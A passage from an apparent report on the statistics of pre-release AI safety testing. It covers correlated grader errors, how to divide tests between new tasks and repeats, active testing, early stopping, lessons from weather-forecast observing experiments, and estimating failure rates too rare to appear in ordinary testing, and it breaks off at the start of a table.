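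The last row shows a way to get below the floor. A small trial with real customers might have an error of 0.8, far noisier than a batch of simulated sessions. But if the trial doesn't share the flaw in the prompts, adding it to one batch narrows the forecast more than any number of further batches could. The developer could also try to measure the flaw by running the same prompts on the previous model and comparing the result with that model's known rate in use.

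If n results have errors with the same variance and a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. This can't exceed 1/ρ, however large n is. At a correlation of 0.8, two results are worth 1.1 independent ones, and no number of results is worth more than 1.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind for sources with jointly Gaussian errors and found that the value of each added source can fall very quickly when the errors are correlated.

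Graders can also share flaws, which limits how much a majority vote can correct their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders, and no number of similarly correlated models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent graders with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the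 time.

Newer models make fewer errors but share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies. Although the models come from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent graders. Ten graders built from five smaller models were worth about 3.5. But the majority vote of the three large models was right on 93% of pairs, compared with 60% for the ten smaller graders, counting ties as wrong. The effective number of independent graders measures how much a group gains from having several members, so it does not show which group to use.

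If a single grader scores every reply, testing more replies can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader, because a stricter or more lenient one would have given a different rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models grade 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. In Messing's safety and political examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as reported. Using three graders and three wordings of the instructions roughly halved the standard error but required nine times as many calls to the graders.

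However, averaging over graders removes only the errors on which they differ. When all of them miss the same failure, as Kohli's nine graders did on 51 pairs, their agreement makes the wrong result look certain. A developer can find such errors only by checking the graders against cases with known labels, like those it used earlier to correct the flagged rate.

### New tasks or more repeats

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A developer can respond by running each task several times, but it could use the same computing power to run more tasks. For a score based on N tasks run R times each, the variance is

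(b + w/R) / N,

where b is how much the success rate varies between tasks and w is the average variance between repeats of one task.

Suppose the variance between tasks and the variance between repeated runs of the same task are both 0.10. A test of 200 tasks, each run once, has a standard error of √(0.20/200), or 3.2 percentage points. Running each task ten times reduces this to 2.3 points. Running 2,000 different tasks once takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 1.0 point. With only 200 tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 2.2 points, because the developer still wouldn't know how typical those tasks are. If the developer cares only about those particular tasks, such as a fixed list of required checks, the variance between tasks drops out of the formula and only repeats reduce the error.

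In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variance by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each with two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The models ran at a setting that limits randomness, so repeats might help more at other settings. Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget for new questions first and then new wordings.

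New tasks take effort to write and check, which can justify more repeats of existing ones. If creating a task takes as much effort as k runs, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the best number of runs per task as √(kw/b), where w is the variance within tasks and b is the variance between them. If each task takes as much effort as 25 runs, the developer should run each one five times when the variances are equal, or about three times with the variances typical of their data. They recommend a pilot with two or three repeats, mainly because a single run of each task isn't enough to estimate b and w separately.

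Repeating each task matters more when a developer wants to know whether the candidate model is worse than the one it would replace. If both models attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out of the difference, but the randomness of individual attempts does not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that in such comparisons the variance from repeated attempts usually exceeds the variance from tasks. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, typical models that solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and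 4.

### Where to put the next test

Test results from some tasks also narrow a forecast more than results from others. Nearly all the uncertainty in the earlier forecast of 6.25 harmful sessions per 10,000 came from the long, unattended sessions, which were only 10% of the 200,000 test sessions but might make up 30% of use.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of observations among groups, now known as Neyman allocation. Each group should receive a number proportional to W × σ, where W is its share of the population the forecast covers and σ is the standard deviation of a single result within it. If a result is flagged with probability q, σ is √(q(1 − q)). The grader flagged 3 in 10,000 short sessions and 13 in 10,000 long ones, so σ is 0.017 for short sessions and 0.036 for long ones. Short sessions make up 70% of the population and long ones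 30%, so W × σ is 0.0121 for short sessions and 0.0108 for long ones, and 53% of the test sessions should be short and 47% long.

With 200,000 sessions divided this way, the standard error would fall from 1.0 to 0.64 per 10,000. The original mix would need about 500,000 sessions to reach the same standard error. If long sessions need more computing power, the developer should divide each group's figure by the square root of the computing power needed per session. If long sessions need nine times as much as other sessions, they should make up 23% of the total, which is still more than twice their original share.

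A sample that overrepresents risky conversations doesn't reflect real use, so the developer has to correct for the imbalance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations look risky, and a reviewer has time to read 100 in total. The reviewer reads 50 of the risky ones and 50 of the other 900, both chosen at random, and finds 10 failures in the first group and 1 in the second. Reporting 11 failures in 100 would greatly overstate the rate. Each risky conversation had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each one read should count as 2. Each of the others had a 1 in 18 chance, so each one read should count as 18. The estimated failure rate is then (10 × 2 + 1 × 18)/1,000, or 3.8%.

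This method is called inverse-probability weighting. A conversation with selection probability π counts 1/π times if the reviewer selects it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected. A single estimate may still be far off. The one failure among the ordinary conversations contributed almost half of the total, and if the reviewer had not selected it, the estimate would have been 2.0%. Importance sampling uses the same weights for failures too rare to find by sampling at random.

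Neyman's rule requires the developer to know how variable each group is before testing it. Active testing avoids this by using a surrogate, usually a smaller model, to predict which cases will be informative, so that people need to label only those. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied it to tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples and used its predictions to estimate the target model's error on each unlabelled case. They then selected cases with larger expected errors with higher probability, and corrected for the imbalance with a refined form of inverse-probability weighting.

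Using a surrogate model to select which cases to label, with up to 400 labels, made the typical estimation error 32% lower than random selection did across four datasets and four versions of the target model. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion. The method did poorly in one instance, which Berrada and colleagues traced to incorrect labels in the dataset. A plausible reason is that a confident surrogate rarely selects cases that look easy, so when it does select one and the label is wrong, that case appears as a large error with a large weight.

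The same approach failed when models wrote out longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that it did no better than random selection on four benchmarks. The surrogate sometimes gave a low chance of selection to questions that the target found difficult, and the few such questions that got selected then dominated the estimate. Their own method gives every question in a group the same weight:

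1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. The evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of the surrogate's answers varies.
3. An approximate form of Neyman's rule gives more labels to groups that are larger or have less consistent answers, with a minimum for every group.
4. The evaluator selects questions at random within each group and weights the results by the size of the group.

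With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random selection, which corresponds to a standard error about 15% lower. Matching the precision of random selection took 15% to 28% fewer labels, with an average of 22.9%. On one benchmark, knowing each group's true variability in advance would have improved the results only slightly, so most of the remaining error came from having few labels. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and Liu and colleagues regard open-ended answers as an unsolved problem.

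A method that finds many failures may still estimate their rate poorly. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 selection strategies on 17 models that classify computer code, and only some findings from image recognition carried over. Strategies based on a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while those based on its internal representation of the input were more reliable for estimating accuracy. Results also varied considerably between tasks and models, so a developer should try a strategy on an older model with known results before relying on it.

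All these methods estimate the average over the developer's initial pool of cases. If that pool consists of unrealistic prompts, better selection helps the developer reach the minimum forecast error sooner but doesn't lower that minimum.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance, so a test may keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. According to the AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of advanced models now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), which makes unnecessary runs a serious waste. The institute has released optstop, a tool that ends a test early, and Pilditch (2026) describes how it works in *Knowing When to Stop*.

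The evaluator first divides the test into groups, typically one model on one benchmark, and sets a maximum number of runs for each. The tasks should run in random order, because otherwise the early ones might all be easy. As results come in, optstop works at two levels:

- **Tasks.** For each task, it calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's success rate on that task with a stated probability, 97% by default. Once the interval is narrower than a chosen width, optstop stops repeating the task.
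- **Groups.** From time to time, it fits a statistical model to all the tasks in a group. This model assumes that success rates differ between tasks but vary around a common average, so the results for one task help to estimate the others. Once the interval for the group's average is narrow enough, optstop skips the rest of the group.

Some results vary so much that reaching the chosen width would take an impractical number of runs. A second rule, called stabilisation, covers these cases by fitting a straight line to the most recent interval widths and ending the test if they have almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule ends the test, the group runs to its full budget. Because both rules depend on the width of the interval, they avoid the bias that comes from stopping when the result looks good.

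Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, because a string of failures can narrow the interval before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. Pilditch tried this on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, while with it the test continued to 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%.

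In that experiment, however, the safeguard applied to any estimate below 10%. At the default threshold of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it. The safeguard also protects only against missing rare successes, so a developer looking for rare harm should score a harmful action as 1 and a harmless session as 0. With the opposite scoring, the success rate would be close to 100% and the safeguard would never apply. Even with the right scoring, optstop couldn't check the coding assistant against its limit, because in optstop's model for pass-or-fail results a task's rate can't fall below 0.25%, or 25 per 10,000, which is five times the limit.

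For more common outcomes, stopping early can greatly reduce the number of test runs. Pilditch tested nine combinations of score type and performance level, using public benchmarks with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. Every planned run went ahead, and optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97%, or 81% on average. The scores at the stopping points differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

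How much an evaluator saves depends on the type of score, how high or low the scores are, and the target width. In experiments with a target width of 5 points, savings were between 59% and 84% for pass-or-fail tests and at least 93% for tests scored on a continuous scale, because each continuous score carries more information. Tests with very high or very low scores tended to finish sooner than those with scores in the middle. In a separate experiment with 100 tasks and five runs each, savings for two pass-or-fail tests were 46% and 52% at a target width of 5 points, and 95% and 87% at 20 points.

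The savings also depend on how many unnecessary runs the original plan included. Ten runs per task is a lot if a model usually gives the same result every time, as on the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied. Pilditch also drew fixed-size samples with the same number of runs as optstop had used. On average across 100 random orderings, these samples came within 1.7 points of the full result for pass-or-fail tests and 0.3 points for continuous scores. An evaluator who had planned a smaller test would have done nearly as well as optstop, but would have had to guess the right size.

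An interval of 5 points can also give a false sense of precision. optstop calculates the interval for the average over the tasks in the test, so it doesn't fully reflect how different another set of tasks might be. In a simulation where the target was the rate across all possible tasks, intervals that should have contained that rate 94% of the time did so only about 80%.

### Precision that the decision does not need

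A target width also doesn't reflect how close the decision is, which determined the value of more data in the heart-attack study. Suppose a developer will restrict any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. With an interval of 45% to 65%, the model would clearly be restricted, but optstop would keep testing. It would stop at 18% to 22%, when the true rate could still be on either side of the threshold.

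The developer of the coding assistant can calculate how likely more data are to change its decision. After one batch of simulated sessions, its estimate is 4.6 per 10,000 and the chance of exceeding the limit is 43%, so it would hold the assistant back. Unlimited further batches would reduce the variance of the forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.200 to 0.167. Before seeing the data, the developer should expect its estimate to shift randomly with a variance equal to that reduction, 0.033, or a standard deviation of 0.18. To justify release, the estimate would have to fall to 3.2 per 10,000, a drop of 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

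The noisy customer trial, with an independent error of 0.8, would have a 6% chance of justifying release, compared with 18% for an independent test with an error of 0.5. Running millions more simulated sessions would therefore be less useful than running a single small trial, even though it would produce a much larger sample.

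## Planning a set of observations with methods from weather forecasting

A developer usually has to choose a set of tests, and what each test adds depends on the others. Meteorologists face the same problem when they choose among satellites, weather balloons and instruments on aircraft. A satellite takes years to build, so they need to estimate how much it would improve forecasts before it has produced any data. They do this with simulations, which they check by removing data from real forecasts.

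### Simulating an instrument before building it

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. To make this estimate, a computer combines its previous forecast with new readings, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. A developer combines a starting forecast with a test result in much the same way.

To judge a proposed instrument, they run an observing system simulation experiment. Masutani, Riishojgaard and colleagues, in *International Collaborative Joint OSSEs*, describe the procedure:

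1. Researchers run a realistic weather model freely for months and treat the result as the true atmosphere.
2. They calculate what today's instruments would have measured in that atmosphere, and add realistic errors.
3. They do the same for the proposed instrument.
4. A second weather model assimilates the readings from today's instruments and makes forecasts.
5. The second model makes the forecasts again, this time with the proposed instrument's readings as well.
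6. The researchers compare both sets of forecasts with the simulated atmosphere.

Researchers can calculate every forecast error exactly in the simulation because they know the full state of its atmosphere, which nobody knows for the real one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced one such simulated atmosphere for several institutes to share. It covers 13 months and includes hurricanes that formed on their own. Its statistics have to be realistic, but it doesn't have to match the weather on any real date. To check the statistics, researchers compared its jet streams, storms and cloud cover with real records.

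The forecasting model should differ substantially from the one that produced the simulated atmosphere. If both use the same equations, all forecast errors come from the starting estimate, so better readings may appear to help more than they would in reality. Early experiments often had this weakness because there were few good models to choose from. In *Idealized Adaptive Observation Strategies for Improving Numerical Weather Prediction* (2001), Morss, Emanuel and Snyder deliberately accepted this weakness to make their results easier to interpret.

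The experiment also has to include the instruments that already exist. After about 15 days without any readings, a forecast resembles the true atmosphere no better than the same month in another year would, so almost any instrument looks valuable by comparison. When researchers simulated a satellite laser that measures wind, the benefit was usually smaller than the engineers expected, because the forecasts already used other information about wind.

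According to Masutani and colleagues, the hardest part is giving the simulated readings realistic errors. Early experiments added independent random errors, but many real errors are correlated. A simulation that leaves out this correlation will overstate the benefit of collecting many readings of the same kind, just as a developer would by treating batches with the same prompts as independent.

The people who run these experiments may also want a particular result. In a presentation on satellites that monitor carbon, NASA (2019) observed that most such experiments were designed to justify a single mission, and that their assumptions about errors were inconsistent. Masutani and colleagues think forecasting centres are better placed to judge between instruments, but the centres may lack the resources.

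### Removing data from past forecasts

In a data-denial experiment, meteorologists repeat past forecasts without the readings from an instrument already in use and see how much worse the forecasts get. *FuXiWeather2* (2026), for example, describes an AI system that estimates the state of the atmosphere from satellite readings. Removing the readings from any one satellite instrument generally made the estimates less accurate.

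Researchers can also use data denial to check simulations. They remove the same instrument, such as the automatic sensors on airliners, from both the real forecasts and the simulated ones. If this degrades the simulated forecasts much more than the real ones, the simulation probably exaggerates the value of new instruments too. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023), a review of these techniques, recommends this calibration. Masutani and colleagues report that most earlier experiments did not include it because it takes so long.

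Each data-denial experiment requires a complete new series of forecasts. Langland and Baker (2004), in *Estimation of observation impact using the NAVDAS adjoint system*, described a much less expensive method, known as forecast sensitivity to observations. It starts with two forecasts for the same moment, one made before assimilating the latest readings and one made after. The change in squared error between them, Δe², is the combined effect of all those readings. The method divides this total among them:

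Δe² ≈ d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + … + dₙgₙ,

where d is the difference between a reading and the value the model expected, and g is how much the squared forecast error changes for each unit of that difference. Suppose a barometer reads 2 units higher than expected and g is −1.5. The reading then contributes −3, which means it reduced the error. If another reads 1 unit lower than expected and g is −0.5, it contributes +0.5 and made the forecast slightly worse.

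Langland and Baker calculated g with an adjoint, a program that traces forecast errors backwards through the model to the readings. This gives a score for every reading, and researchers can add up the scores by instrument, region or altitude. The method works only for forecasting systems that have an adjoint, so researchers later developed a version that instead uses an ensemble, a group of forecasts with slightly different starting points.

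A bad score may reflect a fault in the model rather than the instrument. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (Kawasaki and Kotsuki, 2026) explains that the score measures the effect of the gap between the instrument's reading and the model's prediction. The calculation also assumes that small changes have proportionate effects, which becomes less accurate for forecasts further ahead.

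### Choosing where to take extra readings

Meteorologists can also send aircraft to take extra readings where they expect them to help most. Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, studied how to choose the locations, using an artificial atmosphere with 40 points arranged in a ring. The value at each point, xᵢ, changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂)xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F,

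where F is a constant that keeps the system moving. Leutbecher (2003), in *Adaptive observations, the Hessian metric and singular vectors*, used the same equations with half the ring as ocean, where clouds blocked most readings, and half as land. With F set to 8, small errors double in about two days. The task was to find the ocean point where one extra reading would most improve the forecast for a stretch of coast.

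An obvious choice is the point where the present estimate is most uncertain, but an error there may never reach the coast. An ensemble makes it possible to take both things into account. If y is the value at a possible site and z is the quantity to forecast, one extra reading reduces the variance of the forecast by

cov(y, z)² / (var(y) + r),

where cov(y, z) measures how closely y and z vary together across the ensemble, var(y) is the variance of y, and r is the variance of the instrument's error. Suppose the forecast has a variance of 16 and the instrument error has a variance of 1. At site A, y has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 9 with the forecast, so a reading would remove 81/10, or 8.1, of the variance. At site B, y has a variance of 25 but a covariance of only 5, so a reading would remove 25/26, or about 1. Site B is far more uncertain, but a reading at site A is worth eight times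 as much.

This formula doesn't contain the reading, so forecasters can compare sites before an aircraft takes off. The ensemble transform Kalman filter does the equivalent calculation for full weather models. Those models had between 100,000 and 10 million variables when Leutbecher was writing, but the filter uses only the differences between ensemble members, which greatly reduces the computation. Its predictions didn't always match the improvements that followed. One likely reason is that the weather service used a different method to assimilate the readings than the one used to plan the flights.

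Sometimes the planner also chooses which question to ask. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Kuroki, 2026) considers yes-or-no reports, such as whether a river has risen above a mark on a bridge. If every member of the ensemble has the river well below the mark, the answer will add almost no information. One of the paper's rules therefore picks a mark for which yes and no are about equally likely. In two simplified weather models, choosing the site and the mark together worked better than fixing them in advance or choosing them separately. Similarly, a pass-or-fail test of an AI model is most informative when the developer is unsure whether the model will pass.

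### What extra readings achieved

In real forecasts, the benefits were modest. Majumdar (2016), in *A Review of Targeted Observations*, found that outside the tropics extra readings typically reduced forecast errors by less than 10% on average. They usually improved forecasts of tropical cyclones' paths. The results depended on which cases researchers chose, how they measured errors and which forecasting system they used.

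*The value of targeted observations* (Buizza and colleagues, 2007) reports that the largest reductions in forecast error in earlier campaigns were about 10% to 15%, for quantities such as surface pressure in particular cases. It also notes that aircraft often didn't cover the chosen area, that there were few cases, chosen with bias, and that nobody had cleanly compared the targeted readings with readings from randomly chosen areas.

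Their own study covered 183 cases. Every 12 hours, they identified the part of the ocean where small errors would grow fastest into forecast errors over land. They then repeated the forecasts with different parts of the existing ocean data, including data from random areas of the same size. The table shows the average error in two-day winter forecasts over North America. The forecasts predicted the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level.

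| Pacific observations used | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Random area only | 23.2 |
| Target area only | 19.9 |
| All except the target area | 18.1 |
| All except a random area | 17.1 |
| All | 17.0 |

With no other ocean data, observations from the target area reduced the error by 7.6 metres, or 27.5%. With all the other data available, they reduced it by only 1.1 metres, because the other data already supplied most of the information. Removing a random area made almost no difference, so choosing the area carefully still helped. Over Europe in winter, however, removing the target area was barely worse than removing a random one.

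A developer that judges red teaming only by the failures it finds makes the same mistake as the early campaigns. The developer should compare targeted tests with the same number of randomly chosen ones, and measure how much each set improves the forecast when added to the existing evidence.

The first few observations can also reduce error less than later ones. In the simulation by Morss and colleagues, increasing the number of observing sites from 4 to 8 reduced the average error in the starting estimate by 23%. Going from 16 to 32 reduced it by 85%, because the network could then track whole weather systems, but going from 128 to 256 reduced it by only 28%. A developer that sees little benefit from one small test therefore can't conclude that a larger set would also have little benefit.

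### The forecasting method affects what data are worth

The value of an observation also depends on the forecasting method that uses it. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested this with four AI weather models. They ran each model for 30 days, by which time its forecast had drifted far from the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced one type of variable, such as temperature, with accurate values every six hours and checked whether the other variables improved. A model that has learned how temperature and wind are related should be able to use correct temperatures to improve its wind forecast.

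By the overall measure, errors in the other variables fell by 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet V2 and 20.5% for GraphCast. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the accurate values for Prithvi WxC came from a different historical dataset. The accurate values also had no added errors, so these reductions are closer to an upper limit than to what a real instrument would achieve.

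When the researchers corrected GraphCast's temperatures at all 37 altitudes, errors in its winds roughly tripled, and at one point near the South Pole it produced a wind of nearly 1,900 metres per second. Leaving the 11 highest altitudes uncorrected solved the problem. So even accurate data can make a forecast worse if the forecasting method can't handle them. A planner can guard against this by trying several methods. *Advancing global water cycle science with the upcoming MAGIC satellite mission* (2026) does this for two planned gravity-measuring missions by running the simulated data through four assimilation systems.

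Climate researchers have adapted the method to a different kind of uncertainty. A weather forecast depends heavily on the present state of the atmosphere, whereas a climate projection depends more on future emissions and on how the model represents processes such as cloud formation. In *Toward a Climate OSSE Framework for Satellite Mission Design*, Fridlind, Elsaesser and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a new measurement would narrow the range of projections. In *Calibrated Physics Ensembles and Climate OSSEs*, van Lier-Walqui, Elsaesser and colleagues (2026) describe a method for answering this. They keep many versions of a NASA climate model, all consistent with existing satellite data, and estimate how much a more precise measurement would reduce the uncertainty about which version is right. Their first trial concerns water vapour in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which a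 future NASA satellite might measure.

This is closer to a developer's problem, because the developer is also unsure which description of its system is correct. It could write down several descriptions that fit the existing evidence, such as one in which failures are spread evenly and one in which they occur mostly in long sessions. It could then choose tests whose results should differ depending on which description is correct.

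### A dry run of a test plan

A developer could run a similar simulation before spending anything on a test. Developers would have to find out how well this proposal works in practice. An expert report on American weather forecasting, *Observations in Aid of Weather Prediction for North-America*, recommends starting with specific forecasting problems caused by a lack of data. For a release decision, the problem might be whether a chat assistant fails more than once in 10,000 conversations.

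Suppose the developer plans to grade 30,000 conversations and release the assistant if it finds at most 3 failures. People check every conversation that the grader flags, so false alarms don't count. The developer first assumes a true failure rate, which plays the part of the simulated atmosphere. It then works out how many failures the grader would find and whether the assistant would pass. If the expected number of failures found is m, the probability of passing is

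e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

For example, a safe assistant might fail 0.5 times per 10,000 conversations and an unsafe one 2 times. If the grader catches every failure, m is 1.5 for the safe assistant, which passes 93% of the time, and 6 for the unsafe one, which passes 15% of the time. But if the grader misses half of all failures, m falls to 3 for the unsafe assistant, which then passes 65% of the time.

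The developer can now compare this plan with others. The plan in the last row of the table adds a second grader, which catches half of the failures the first one misses and requires as many grading calls as doubling the sample.

| Plan | Safe / unsafe pass, grader catches all | Safe / unsafe pass, grader misses half | Value in points, catches all | Value in points, misses half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
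| 30,000 conversations, at most 3 failures | 93% / 15% | 99% / 65% | 57 | 2 |
| 60,000 conversations, at most 6 failures | 97% / 5% | over 99% / 61% | 72 | 7 |
| 60,000 conversations, at most 3 failures | 65% / 0.2% | 93% / 15% | 52 | 57 |
| 30,000 conversations, at most 3 failures, two graders | 93% / 15% | 97% / 34% | 57 | 37 |

The values use the earlier payoffs and a 20% chance that the assistant is unsafe. A plan's value is 80 times the share of safe assistants that pass, minus 120 times the share of unsafe ones that pass.

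Doubling both the sample and the limit looks best if the developer assumes a perfect grader, but if the grader misses half of the failures, it still passes 61% of unsafe assistants and is worth almost nothing. Doubling the sample but keeping the limit at 3 works reasonably well in both cases, although with a perfect grader it would hold back 35% of safe assistants. The second grader also helps, but only if it doesn't miss the same failures as the first.

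The dry run can also show what the developer should find out first. Suppose the developer considers the two cases equally likely. Its best plan now would be 60,000 conversations with a limit of 3, worth about 54 points on average. If it first learned how many failures the grader misses, it could choose the best plan for whichever case is true and expect about 64 points. Checking the grader is therefore worth up to 10 points.

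Unrealistic test conversations could have the same effect as a poor grader. If they provoke only half as many failures as real use, and the grader misses half of those, m is 1.5 for the unsafe assistant. It would then pass 93% of the time under the original plan, which is the pass rate intended for a safe one. A developer will not discover this problem if it assumes its conversations are realistic both when it runs the simulation and when it interprets the test. Meteorologists simulate the atmosphere with one model and forecast with another for much the same reason.

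### Data denial with past releases

To check which evidence has been useful, the developer could apply data denial to its past releases. It would need the evidence it had before each release and the failure rate it measured afterwards. It would forecast each rate twice with the same fixed rule, once from all the evidence and once with one source left out. If the forecasts got no worse without, say, the red-team results, those results probably added little to the forecasts, though they might still have helped the developer fix faults.

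If the rule uses anything the developer learned after the release in question, the forecasts will look better than they could have been at the time. A developer has little need for Langland and Baker's shortcut, because recalculating a forecast from a handful of test results is almost instant.

It should remove related sources together as well as one at a time. Suppose the forecast for the coding assistant used two batches of simulated sessions with the same prompts and one small customer trial. With the earlier error figures, the forecast's standard deviation is 0.38 on the logarithmic scale. Removing one batch raises it only to 0.39, so each batch seems to add almost nothing. Removing both raises it to 0.62, while removing the trial raises it to 0.43. A developer that only tested removing one batch at a time might cancel both.

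### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

Meteorologists know the main equations that govern the atmosphere, so a simulated atmosphere can produce realistic storms that nobody programmed in. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI system will behave among millions of users. In the dry run, the developer assumed the failure rates and the share of failures that the grader missed. The simulation can show which plan works best under each assumption, but not which assumption is true. It also won't produce a kind of failure that the developer hasn't imagined.

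AI developers also have far fewer past cases than weather forecasters. Buizza and colleagues compared forecasts on 183 occasions, all governed by the same physics. A developer might have eight comparable releases, enough to estimate the typical size of its forecast errors only to within about 25%. In the coding example, removing the trial increases the standard deviation by only about 13%, so the developer could easily miss the difference.

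Forecasting several kinds of failure for each release, as OpenAI did with 20 kinds for GPT-5.4, would provide more comparisons. But forecasts for the same model can share errors, for example if customers start using it for longer tasks. Twenty forecasts for one release therefore provide less information than one forecast for each of 20 releases. Older releases may also be a poor guide to new ones, because tests that predicted a chatbot's behaviour may be much less useful for an agent that edits files and runs commands.

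## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing

The test plans so far looked for failures that happen about once in 10,000 conversations, so a sample of tens of thousands should contain a few. Some failures matter even when they are much rarer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that follows one message in 10 million would happen about 250 times a day, but an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) argues that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

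### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is an independent trial. The chance that n conversations contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that a test of n conversations finds no failures falls to about 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. So if the test finds none, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

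For the coding assistant, whose limit is 5 harmful sessions in 10,000, a test of 6,000 sessions with no failures would be enough to show that the rate is below the limit. The small customer trial of 2,000 sessions, even with no failures, could show only that the rate is below 15 in 10,000, three times the limit. If the test finds one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the developer needs about 9,500 sessions.

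If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of including the failure. The developer would need to test 30 million for a 95% chance. For the same reason, OpenAI couldn't use deployment simulation for behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so the rule of three requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper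 limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

AI developers can run conversations in parallel, so running 30 million takes a lot of computing power but less than 12 years. Grading them is harder. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations would raise 3,000 false alarms, mixed in with about three real failures. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs 60 million conversations to have the same chance of finding one.

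The conversations also have to be independent. If the developer ran 30,000 prompts 1,000 times each without a failure, and failures depend entirely on the prompt, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 10 million.

### Rare requests and rare replies

Each request x has its own probability p(x) of producing a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the deployment distribution. A rate of one in a million could mean that one request in a million fails every time, or that every request fails once in a million replies. If a developer picked 1,000 requests at random and generated 30,000 replies to each, there would be only a 0.1% chance of seeing any failures in the first case. In the second case, the developer could expect 30.

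Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it checks only one reply per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round the safety training. Each model answered every request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then 10,000 more times with the usual randomness. Another model judged whether the replies were harmful.

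| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
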